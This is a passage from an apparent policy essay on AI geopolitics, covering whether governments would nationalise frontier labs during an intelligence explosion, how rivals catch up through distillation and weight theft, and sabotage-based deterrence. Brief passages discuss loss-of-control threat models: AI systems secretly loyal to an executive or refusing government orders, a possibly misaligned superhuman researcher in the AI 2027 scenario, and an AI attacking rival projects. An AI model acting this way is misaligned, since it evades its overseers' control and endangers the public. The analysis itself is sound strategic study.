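Other measures cover cybersecurity, customers, permitted uses, the containment of dangerous models, joint research and special taxes. A government could combine measures to suit the problem. If foreign states were hiring away the best researchers, the government might restrict researchers' travel. If China developed swarms of AI-controlled drones, it might demand seats on company boards and require laboratories to devote resources to military work. Buying a company outright would make most sense if the company were small and had a uniquely dangerous product, such as software that designs lethal viruses.

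The thesis is convincing for ordinary conditions but less so for an intelligence explosion, because a government that believed its survival was at stake would probably find ways around the legal and financial obstacles. It would also have less time to escalate gradually. Over several years, officials could try reporting rules first, then board seats, and consider ownership only if both failed. In an explosion lasting months, they would have few chances to learn that a mild measure was not working, and they might go straight to a severe one. The Cairo Review expects private ownership to continue but makes an exception for a sudden jump in capabilities.

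### What would move Washington

The Cairo Review describes three stages of American government control. In the first, visibility, companies report large training runs, compute clusters and incidents, and let the government evaluate their models. In the second, conditional permission, officials also get a say over some deployments and the release of model weights. The third, operational integration, goes further, with companies developing classified systems, the government directing part of their capacity, and selected models moving to secure facilities. Hard nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these arrangements fail or a crisis occurs. But if control means prevailing in a dispute, the government could gain it well before nationalisation, once officials can block a release that the company wants.

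The article names four triggers that could push Washington to operational integration or beyond. A model might cross a recognised threshold in hacking, biology, strategic planning or autonomous research. Officials might find out too late about a major training run or a jump in ability. The armed forces might become so dependent on frontier models that they demanded the power to override the companies. The fourth trigger is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough. An intelligence explosion inside an American company would cross the threshold for autonomous research almost by definition. If the company kept its best systems for internal use, officials might also find out too late.

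### Why Beijing might steer its companies

China's government could seize an AI company more easily than America's could, but it has less need to. It already has a hold over compute, procurement and licensing, and it can also influence firms through data rules and party channels. If it would win most disputes with a company anyway, formal ownership would add little to its control.

Seizing a company could also destroy what made it valuable. Chinese laboratories depend on entrepreneurs, commercial customers, open research networks and young engineers who could work elsewhere. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised laboratory might fall behind, even with privileged access to state compute, if its best researchers left or its managers spent their time reporting to officials. It therefore expects Beijing to provide private developers with state infrastructure and regulate them, but not take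 them over.

A single secret state project would also be badly suited to China's economic priorities. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in areas such as manufacturing, healthcare and public services, and are not aiming for AGI.

Five developments could change Beijing's approach, according to The Cairo Review. An indispensable laboratory might resist official guidance. A model might contribute to a serious safety incident or to political unrest. War or a crisis over Taiwan might break out, or sanctions might threaten the supply of compute. American companies might cross a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms whose incentives didn't match the state's. Chinese companies might move their computing abroad, out of the government's reach. Even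 then, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing and direct instructions, and it would formally nationalise a company only if these could not control it.

An intelligence explosion in the United States could therefore make both the US and Chinese governments react. The US government would be responding to a company on its territory that it might not control, and the Chinese government to the prospect of falling too far behind to catch up.

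### How AI 2027 puts these reactions in order

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's team published in April 2025, has both the American and Chinese governments react this way. China centralises first. In 2026 it realises that it is losing for lack of compute, and it starts sending all the new AI chips it makes or smuggles to one huge site, the Centralized Development Zone. The site has about 10 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute, roughly as much as a single top American laboratory.

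The leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, pulls ahead by using its own models for research. Its Agent-1 is particularly good at AI research, but the same training makes it a good hacker, and it could help terrorists design biological weapons. The company reassures the government that the model will refuse such requests. When the more capable Agent-2 arrives in early 2027, the president considers nationalising OpenBrain but decides against it because industry advisers warn that this would ruin a successful company. He settles for stricter security requirements in OpenBrain's defence contract.

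Then China steals Agent-2, and the US government responds by adding military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. By the middle of the year, Agent-2 and Agent-3 have automated most of the company's research and made progress ten times as fast. They then create Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. After the press learns that Agent-4 may be misaligned, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the project. The scenario has two endings, which differ in whether this committee slows development.

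In *AI 2027*, the American government gains control mainly after shocks, and it doesn't need to own OpenBrain to do so. OpenBrain's success also protects it for a while, because the president is reluctant to disturb a company that is winning. *AI 2027* is a constructed scenario, so it can't show how likely any of this is. It also depicts a more centralised China than *The Cairo Review* does, although the threat of an American company about to automate its research might push Beijing from steering AI development to controlling it directly.

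### What a seized laboratory might lose

Cowen doubts that the US government could run an AI company effectively, and he sees other limits on its power. In *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, a Marginal Revolution post about the June 2026 order, he points out that the government needs the companies to stay in business and that they rely heavily on foreign researchers and customers. The government also wants to use access to American models to gain influence abroad, but it can't easily control what foreigners do with that access. A rule restricting models to US citizens would be hard to enforce, because a foreign agent could hire an American or fake citizenship. The government also has to stay ahead of China while open models keep improving. Cowen expects similar clashes to recur, each weakening both the companies and the government.

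Libertarians object to soft as well as hard nationalisation. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, criticises proposals such as Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to own half of each large AI company. Thierer argues that competition reveals which technologies and businesses work. He says that if the government co-owned AI firms, officials would have to decide which deserved support and what they should build, and innovation would stagnate. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. His argument is about what governments should do, so it affects the forecast only if officials believe it or see the damage soon enough to stop nationalising.

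In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former frontier lab employee, describes the damage in more detail. In this imagined scenario, the government first demands access to an existing model, which is out of date within a few months. It then gets the newest model and discovers that refusals to do some military work are built into the weights, so it forces the company to train a version without them. Employees work less hard, and three or four crucial researchers leave within a month. Investors worry about the company's huge commitments to buy compute, so the government guarantees its debts in exchange for board seats. Security clearances then divide the staff, development slows to the pace of a defence contractor, and the company the government now controls falls behind the frontier.

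The story is invented but draws on real features of these companies. Much of the knowledge needed to train a frontier model is unwritten and known only to particular researchers, many of whom are rich enough to leave whenever they like. Meta hired top researchers from its competitors for tens of millions of dollars each, but when jhallard was writing in early 2026, it had still not regained a place among the leading American laboratories.

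### What changes when AI does the research

These objections assume that a laboratory needs its researchers, which it largely wouldn't during an intelligence explosion, as jhallard concedes. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable people breaks under pressure, but one in which 15 executives supervise automated research is much more like a defence contractor. The government knows how to replace executives, regulate them or threaten them with personal liability. It might therefore do best to wait until automation has removed the staff's leverage, a strategy jhallard calls "nationalization by patience".

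This is a stronger reply to Cowen's doubt that the government could run the companies than to his other points. Automated researchers would reduce the need for foreign staff, but the government would still have to enforce its restrictions, and open models would still improve. The government would also depend on AI systems that someone else had trained. If those systems refused its orders, or were secretly loyal to a chief executive, occupying the data centres would not give officials control of the research.

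A government that waited too long to take control might no longer be able to coerce the company, because the automation that makes employees dispensable also makes the company more powerful. The best time for a takeover would be after the researchers had lost their leverage but before the company had become stronger than the state. That period might last years in a slow intelligence explosion but only weeks in a fast one.

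### One state-run project or two

Nationalisation reduces the number of powers when it puts companies that could check one another under a single command. Suppose that three American and two Chinese companies could all build superintelligence, and no government can overrule them. If Washington takes control of its three, the number of powers falls from five to three. If Beijing then does the same, it falls to two. Nationalisation can't reduce it to one, because neither government can nationalise the other's companies.

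The outcome would be unipolar only if one state's project were too far ahead for the other's to check it. A government takeover could help create such a lead. Aschenbrenner wants to combine the best Western scientists with every available chip, and better security would make the leader's weights harder to steal. But if jhallard is right about the harm coercion would do, a takeover before research is automated would narrow the lead, and some of the researchers who left might continue their work abroad.

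The takeover could also provoke China into centralising its own AI development. The Cairo Review warns that Chinese analysts already interpret Washington's dealings with AI companies as militarisation, while American analysts see Chinese state steering as effectively nationalisation. If Washington openly seized a company during an intelligence explosion, Beijing would have little reason to believe that the purpose was purely domestic. It might pool its own companies' chips and researchers, or try to steal the American company's model weights, as it does in *AI 2027*. If the American lead was narrow enough, or the theft succeeded, there would be two rival state projects. Otherwise, China's response would come too late, and the US government would inherit the dominant position that the company had been about to reach.

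## The view that other projects would keep pace

A leading project could dominate the world, or give its government the means to do so, only if it stayed well ahead. People who expect power to remain with several actors doubt that it would. Ideas leak, outsiders copy models, and rivals can buy many of the same chips, so other projects might soon follow the first into an intelligence explosion.

### Hanson's case against a local explosion

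In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson argued that powerful technologies grow out of many small innovations that people make in many places and that mostly spread. He expected AI to develop the same way. He thought a mind's ability depends less on a clever design than on a huge stock of knowledge and skills, which nobody can build quickly alone. A project with a better design would still need that stock, and it could trade for it more cheaply than recreate it, which would benefit its trading partners too.

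Hanson illustrated this with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which claims that its tools for making tools improve one another so fast that it will soon outgrow the world economy. Few investors would believe this. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, tried a similar plan in the 1960s. His team planned to use computers to make better computer tools, then use those to make even better ones. The tools turned out to be very important, but other people adopted them and Engelbart's team never gained a large lead.

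He also drew on the history of economic growth. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow many times faster, and he argued that the gains from industry spread more widely than those from farming because knowledge travelled more easily. Britain industrialised first, but other countries soon used the same machines. The example also supports the opposing view, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold before other countries caught up.

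Modern AI fits Hanson's picture only partly. Large models get much of their ability from enormous amounts of data, and rival teams often reach similar results within months. But each developer trains a whole model of its own instead of trading pieces of minds with others, as Hanson expected they would. Innovations now spread largely by copying, which a leader can try to prevent.

### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

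Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* argues that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving itself, someone will probably build one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre system would already be valuable, so many companies would be using and refining similar ones. By the time the leading project had an AI that was extremely good at improving itself, its competitors would have AI almost as good.

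Christiano proposed defining a takeoff as slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so even his "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history.

Human evolution is the usual counterexample. Our brains are not very different from chimpanzees', yet we have vastly more power over the world. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so it left large gains in that ability untouched until late. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and are less likely to miss such gains.

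So far, events have followed the order he expected, since AI took over much of the coding at leading companies well before it could do all their research. His output test is still undecided. But gradual progress doesn't guarantee that rivals keep pace. One project can stay ahead while progress is smooth, as Kokotajlo argued a year later, and many small advances made in secret can add up to a large one.

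Later arguments for a multipolar outcome are more specific about timing. To pull far ahead, a leader must double its capability several times before its nearest rival starts doing the same. If each new model takes three to six months to train, a lead of a few months leaves little time for this, though how much the leader can gain in those months depends on how fast the explosion is. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also reasons about a world with several capable developers, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

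### How a follower can catch up

The easiest way for rivals to keep up is to learn what worked for the leader. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Merely knowing that a method works helps rivals, because they can then concentrate on it.

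A follower still needs chips for experiments, perhaps three months for a new training run, and researchers who can fill in the missing details. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still need a lot of compute for research even though they copy ideas. The leader can also copy its followers, especially when they publish their work.

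Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. They can explain an idea in their first week, though their new employer must then train a model that uses it. A follower needs money to attract them, and the leaders usually have more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at China's DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Secrets can also be stolen. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Job changes and theft would both spread less knowledge once AI systems made most of the discoveries.

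Distillation transfers abilities rather than ideas from a strong "teacher" model to the follower's own "student" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes one project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

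A follower can start distilling on the day the leader releases a model, and it needs relatively little data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 model takes around 4 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But small distilled models lose much of the original's ability. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Developers also need expensive reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error, to build strong reasoning. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not close it.

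Stealing the leader's weights is quicker and more complete, because the thief gets the finished model without training anything. The thief needs a skilled hacker or a helpful insider, and then enough chips to run the model. A project with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies, so it would do research more slowly even with the same AI. The stolen model would also start to go out of date as soon as the leader trained its successor. Leading developers take the threat seriously, and Anthropic gave the security of its weights as one reason for delaying its next training run.

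Getting more compute is slower because it requires money, electricity and chips, and in China's case a way around American export controls. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. They also report that the amount of new capacity doubles every nine months, so a follower has to expand quickly just to keep its share. Renting foreign data centres or smuggling chips takes less time than building a chip industry. Epoch AI doubts that the gap between American and Chinese models will narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less certain about the longer run.

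Publishing the weights can make up for part of the shortage. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had to stop accepting subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights would let other organisations run K3 on their own machines. That would help Moonshot spread its model, but wouldn't give it more chips for training the next one.

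Followers can also merge. Suppose the leader has 40 per cent of the world's AI compute and three rivals have 20 per cent each. Together, the rivals have 50 per cent more compute than the leader. To merge, they would need to agree on who was in charge and trust one another with their secrets. A government could order companies to pool their chips within weeks, while a voluntary merger might take many months to negotiate and get past regulators. Experiments can run in separate data centres, but a single large training run is harder to spread across them. Merging would help prevent one project from dominating, but it would also reduce the number of centres of power from four to two.

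### The dispute over distillation

Distillation has become the most contested of these methods. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". They alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, often through resellers that hid where the requests came from. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and said that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

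China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies distil Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

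There is more doubt about how much Chinese companies gain from distilling American models than about whether they do it. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and listed it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In a comment quoted by Just Security, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

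The agencies' most striking example is their claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) imply that Fable 5 became public around 9 June 2026, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot used Fable 5's answers in less than six weeks. The advisory's claim that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 is harder to accept. R1 came out about seven months before GPT-5, so only later versions could have benefited.

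Moonshot's next release was a rough test of whether Chinese developers depended on distillation. After American companies strengthened their defences against it, Chinese developers went about two months without a major new model, and many people took this as proof of dependence. In late October Moonshot launched the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, treats the release as a clear counterexample and cites Moonshot's statement that K3's gains came mainly from original changes to the model's architecture. However, Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro partly on answers it had collected before the defences improved.

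The answer affects how much control a leader has over its followers. If distillation explains most of their progress, the leader can slow them down by restricting access to its models. White House official Michael Kratsios made a similar argument in April, predicting that companies relying on distillation would suffer as detection improved. If Chinese projects progress mainly through their own engineering, restricting access would slow them much less.

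### How close the followers are

In November 2026, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He knows about at least one company's unreleased work, but he also runs a company that competes with the Chinese developers and supports export controls against them.

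Published scores support his view of the American companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind with 166 points. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, eight points above Gemini 4 Argon. The average gap between the best closed and open-weight models in early 2026 was also eight points, which Epoch AI equated to about four months.

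Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a rough guide to China's position because the best of them are Chinese. Raschka takes the score of an open-weight model and finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, makes a similar comparison for Epoch AI using only cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute compares models on hacking tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

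| Estimate | Date in 2026 | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Months or days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | 29 May | General | Average of the best models since January | 4 months |
| Barry | 16 October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
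| AISI | July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4–7 months |

The followers are further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, and hacking is one of the quickest ways for a leader to turn better AI into power. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 but had since narrowed. A few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber operations when it was released, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

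*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, so the larger figure is probably closer to the real gap.

All the figures in the table also measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes these two gaps. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Moonshot might need more than 93 days to reach 368, especially if it had less compute or lost access to American models.

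### A leader that keeps its best model to itself

Every measurement above covers only released models, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for three months before releasing it, its real lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about six months. A company in an intelligence explosion would have good reason to wait much longer, because it could use its best model to build the next one while selling an older model to the public.

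If the leader withheld its best models, outsiders would badly underestimate its lead. Followers would keep catching up with the last model it had released, so published gaps would shrink, perhaps to nothing, even as its internal models moved further ahead. Nobody outside could distil those models or learn which methods had produced them. Epoch AI says that withheld models limit distillation, and it expects leading companies' use of AI in their own research to widen the capability gap, possibly even if the compute gap stays the same.

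One reply is that secrecy makes theft more attractive. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that stopping China from stealing weights becomes more important as distillation gets harder. Stolen weights could let a thief bypass every restriction on access. But the thief would first have to discover that a secret model existed, and would have to steal again each time the leader built a much better one. In *AI 2027*, China steals one model but still falls behind the leader's later models.

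A second reply is that a leader that kept its best model secret would lose money and useful information from customers, who are a major source of the funds it needs for chips. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training directly on users' feedback as an area where closed companies could dominate. A model with no outside users gets no such feedback. However, the leader could pay its bills by selling a weaker model, or software and designs that its secret model had produced. It could also use savings or government money for a few months. The need for revenue would therefore constrain a long intelligence explosion much more than a short one.

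Competition also pushes companies to release their models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the Chinese model cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 at launch and scored 55 on one widely used index, compared with 58 for Opus. With a rival that close and that cheap, Anthropic would lose customers if it held back its improvements. But a company only has to release a model better than its best competitor's, so the larger its lead, the more of its progress it can keep private.

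Secrecy would most hurt followers with little compute, because they rely on the leader's work to catch up. OpenAI and Google can train frontier models without that help. If Anthropic secretly began an intelligence explosion, either company might start its own a few months later with comparable resources. The case that rivals would keep pace is therefore much stronger for the large American companies than for everyone else.

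### Several companies under one state

American companies that must all obey the president count as one centre of power, even if they compete fiercely for customers. They could not check the government's power, and they would need its permission to use their AI to check one another.

Government control over AI companies is likely to be partial. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that the US government could restrict foreigners' access to a company's models. Deciding what the company's researchers work on, or what values its AI has, would require much more authority. A government might have the final say over exports while companies kept the final say over research, so there would be one centre of power for some decisions and several for others.

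Having several companies can even make it easier for the government to get them to cooperate. Officials can give contracts, chips and electricity to whichever company cooperates, and the others may give in to avoid falling behind. But if the companies all refused together, they would be harder to punish because the government would have no other company to turn to.

Power could therefore end up in one place even if rivals kept pace with the leader. If the US government took control of all the American AI companies during an intelligence explosion, its lead would be measured against the nearest project outside American control. Amodei estimates that this lead could be 6 to 12 months rather than a few months.

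## The view that rivals and allies would force a shared arrangement

If the US government controlled every American AI company and was 6 to 12 months ahead of China, China would have those months to catch up, stop the American project or negotiate. Other countries would have the same options but less hope of catching up. People who expect a shared outcome think that enough governments would interfere or bargain, and that the leading country would rather share control of AI than fight for sole control.

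### Why a likely winner would meet resistance

If a rival alone had superintelligence, a country might lose even its nuclear deterrent, and with it any means of refusing later demands. A government that expected this would accept large risks to prevent it, even though it can tolerate being behind in trade or conventional weapons. The rival's good intentions would offer little protection, since nobody could verify them and they might change with the next president. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

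Allies have other ways to apply pressure. Making advanced chips depends on firms in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought suggests that such countries could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines from the United States, sell them to China instead, or close their markets to American AI products. They could also build a rival project together, as France, Germany, Spain and Britain did with Airbus, partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners. These threats sound far-fetched today but would be more plausible if governments believed superintelligence was close.

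However, threats to cut off supplies work slowly, because the leader would keep every chip it already owned. Allies would therefore have much more leverage if the intelligence explosion lasted years than if it lasted months.

Foreign pressure would also tend to bring a private project under its own government's control. An American company can't promise China that the United States will hold back, and a president can promise it only with the power to make the company comply. A deal between states therefore usually requires at least soft nationalisation.

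### Threatening to sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of how threats could restrain a leader. It describes an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes a bid for dominance has its AI project disabled by rivals before it succeeds. Each state knows that the others can do this, so none expects a bid to work.

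The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM the threatened state acts first instead of threatening punishment after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. A state that sabotages a project doesn't have to reveal itself, because a high risk of failure makes the project less attractive whoever is responsible.

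A worried state would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally to physical attacks on the data centre. With each step, it would warn the leader that worse could follow.

Rivals would mainly need to see whether the leader had handed AI research over entirely to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion" and want to deter it above all, because it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model, so rivals would also need hackers, informants or inspections.

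Attacking the project is easier, at least for now. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have lax security and that powerful states could interrupt supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Without rules, rivals might attack in a panic or on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to tell one another what would provoke sabotage, keep data centres away from cities and gradually introduce inspections. They also want leaders to avoid fortifying their projects in ways that suggest a bid for dominance. Eventually, several states would supervise a slow intelligence recursion together and agree on how to divide the benefits. Until then, the threat of sabotage would deter any one state from trying to dominate, and would give reluctant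 governments a reason to accept the inspections that an agreement needs.

### Would the threats work?

Governments must first be frightened enough to act. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the theory as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and therefore use force to stop a rival. He and Peter Wildeford have questioned whether states would have that much foresight, and whether either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers routinely prepare for such conflicts, and that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into a much larger advantage.

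Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state threatened with sabotage has little to gain by giving in. It would certainly lose its project if it stopped, but if it continued, it would lose the project only if the sabotage worked. The threat must therefore include something beyond the loss of the project, such as a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a state that won't stop, since it would have to spend time and money protecting its data centres, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable reply, but on this account threats would only slow the leader down. That would keep the world multipolar only if someone else used the time to catch up, or if sabotage kept working.

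Another critic, David Abecassis, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years, and that inspections could support earlier limits if rivals had too little time to react.

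Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear threshold for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague threats can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a national blackout is unmistakable, while the change from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them may be gradual and take place inside a company, so rivals could easily act too early or too late.

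Deterrence would also change as the leader's AI improved. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. A one-sided intelligence explosion could make the leader's project this resistant, because its AI would be good at finding and repairing weaknesses in its systems. The leader's AI could also attack followers' projects, so the threat of malfunction would no longer be mutual.

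### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race for superintelligence is against the leader's interests. Calls for an American race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they make racing extremely dangerous.

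A state racing to build dominant AI would face three dangers in turn. Its adversaries might attack before it succeeded. If they didn't, it might lose control of its own AI. The AI would have to improve very quickly to outclass every army and every other AI system, and such rapid progress leaves the least time to develop reliable methods of control. Even if the state kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over the country's own institutions as over its enemies, which would make a coup much easier.

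Better security wouldn't remove the first danger, because rivals who can't keep pace by stealing the project's work have more reason to attack it. Gathering the work in a few guarded sites also makes it easier to destroy. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that were behind regularly resorted to military conflict.

On this view, the leader could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide its progress, but other countries could monitor its energy use, supply chains and researchers. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but that requires a close race in which nobody has time for safety. A one-sided intelligence explosion would rule out the third possibility unless the rivals were badly misinformed.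 They would have less reason to wait than if they were having intelligence explosions of their own.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the other state holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A state should therefore hold back if p is above 1/9, so even a verification system that is far from perfect could be good enough.

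The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival was holding back for holding back to be its own better choice. If it were 11, racing would always be the better choice, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers keep this payoff low, but a government whose project was far ahead and seemed to be under control might well put it at 11.

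In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, while waiting carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it instead. If both outcomes are equally bad for America, building is safer, so the government would choose to build. Waiting becomes safer only if an agreement brings the risk of China building it below 10 per cent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

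Inspections are a common obstacle to such agreements because they can reveal military secrets as well as cheating. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, since developing it would need enormous data centres that countries could keep separate from their military AI. They concede that monitoring would be harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required. A software-driven intelligence explosion would increase the need for verification, but it would also make verification harder by producing such algorithms.

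### What a longer lead does to the race

The size of the lead affects how much the leader needs to race as well as how its rivals behave. In Forethought's note on merging all Western projects, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that a country with a long lead can slow down later without losing it. If the United States were twelve months ahead, it could spend six on safety work and still finish first, but with a two-month lead it could not. Speeding up American development now could therefore reduce racing at the most dangerous stage.

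However, a merger, like a government takeover, could provoke China into pooling its own projects or stealing the weights, perhaps before adequate security was in place. The American lead might then stay the same or shrink. China might also blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

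A blockade would do little to stop an intelligence explosion that ran on chips already installed in America, but it would limit how quickly the leader could expand. Politics could also stop the United States from using its extra time, because a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause halfway through.

How much a lead provokes rivals probably depends on whether they think they can still catch up. A lead of a few months leaves China with good reason to keep competing. If the lead becomes so long that competing is hopeless, China's remaining options are theft, sabotage, a blockade or a deal. A longer lead could therefore make both bargaining and war between the two countries more likely.

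The leader could reassure its rivals by limiting its own lead. Forethought suggests, among other options, requiring the leader to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The sales would keep buyers from falling too far behind while letting the leader keep its newest system.

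### A joint project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a more ambitious bargain, in which a group of countries would jointly own the leading project. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the AI project from day to day, and its partners would have real influence over a few major decisions.

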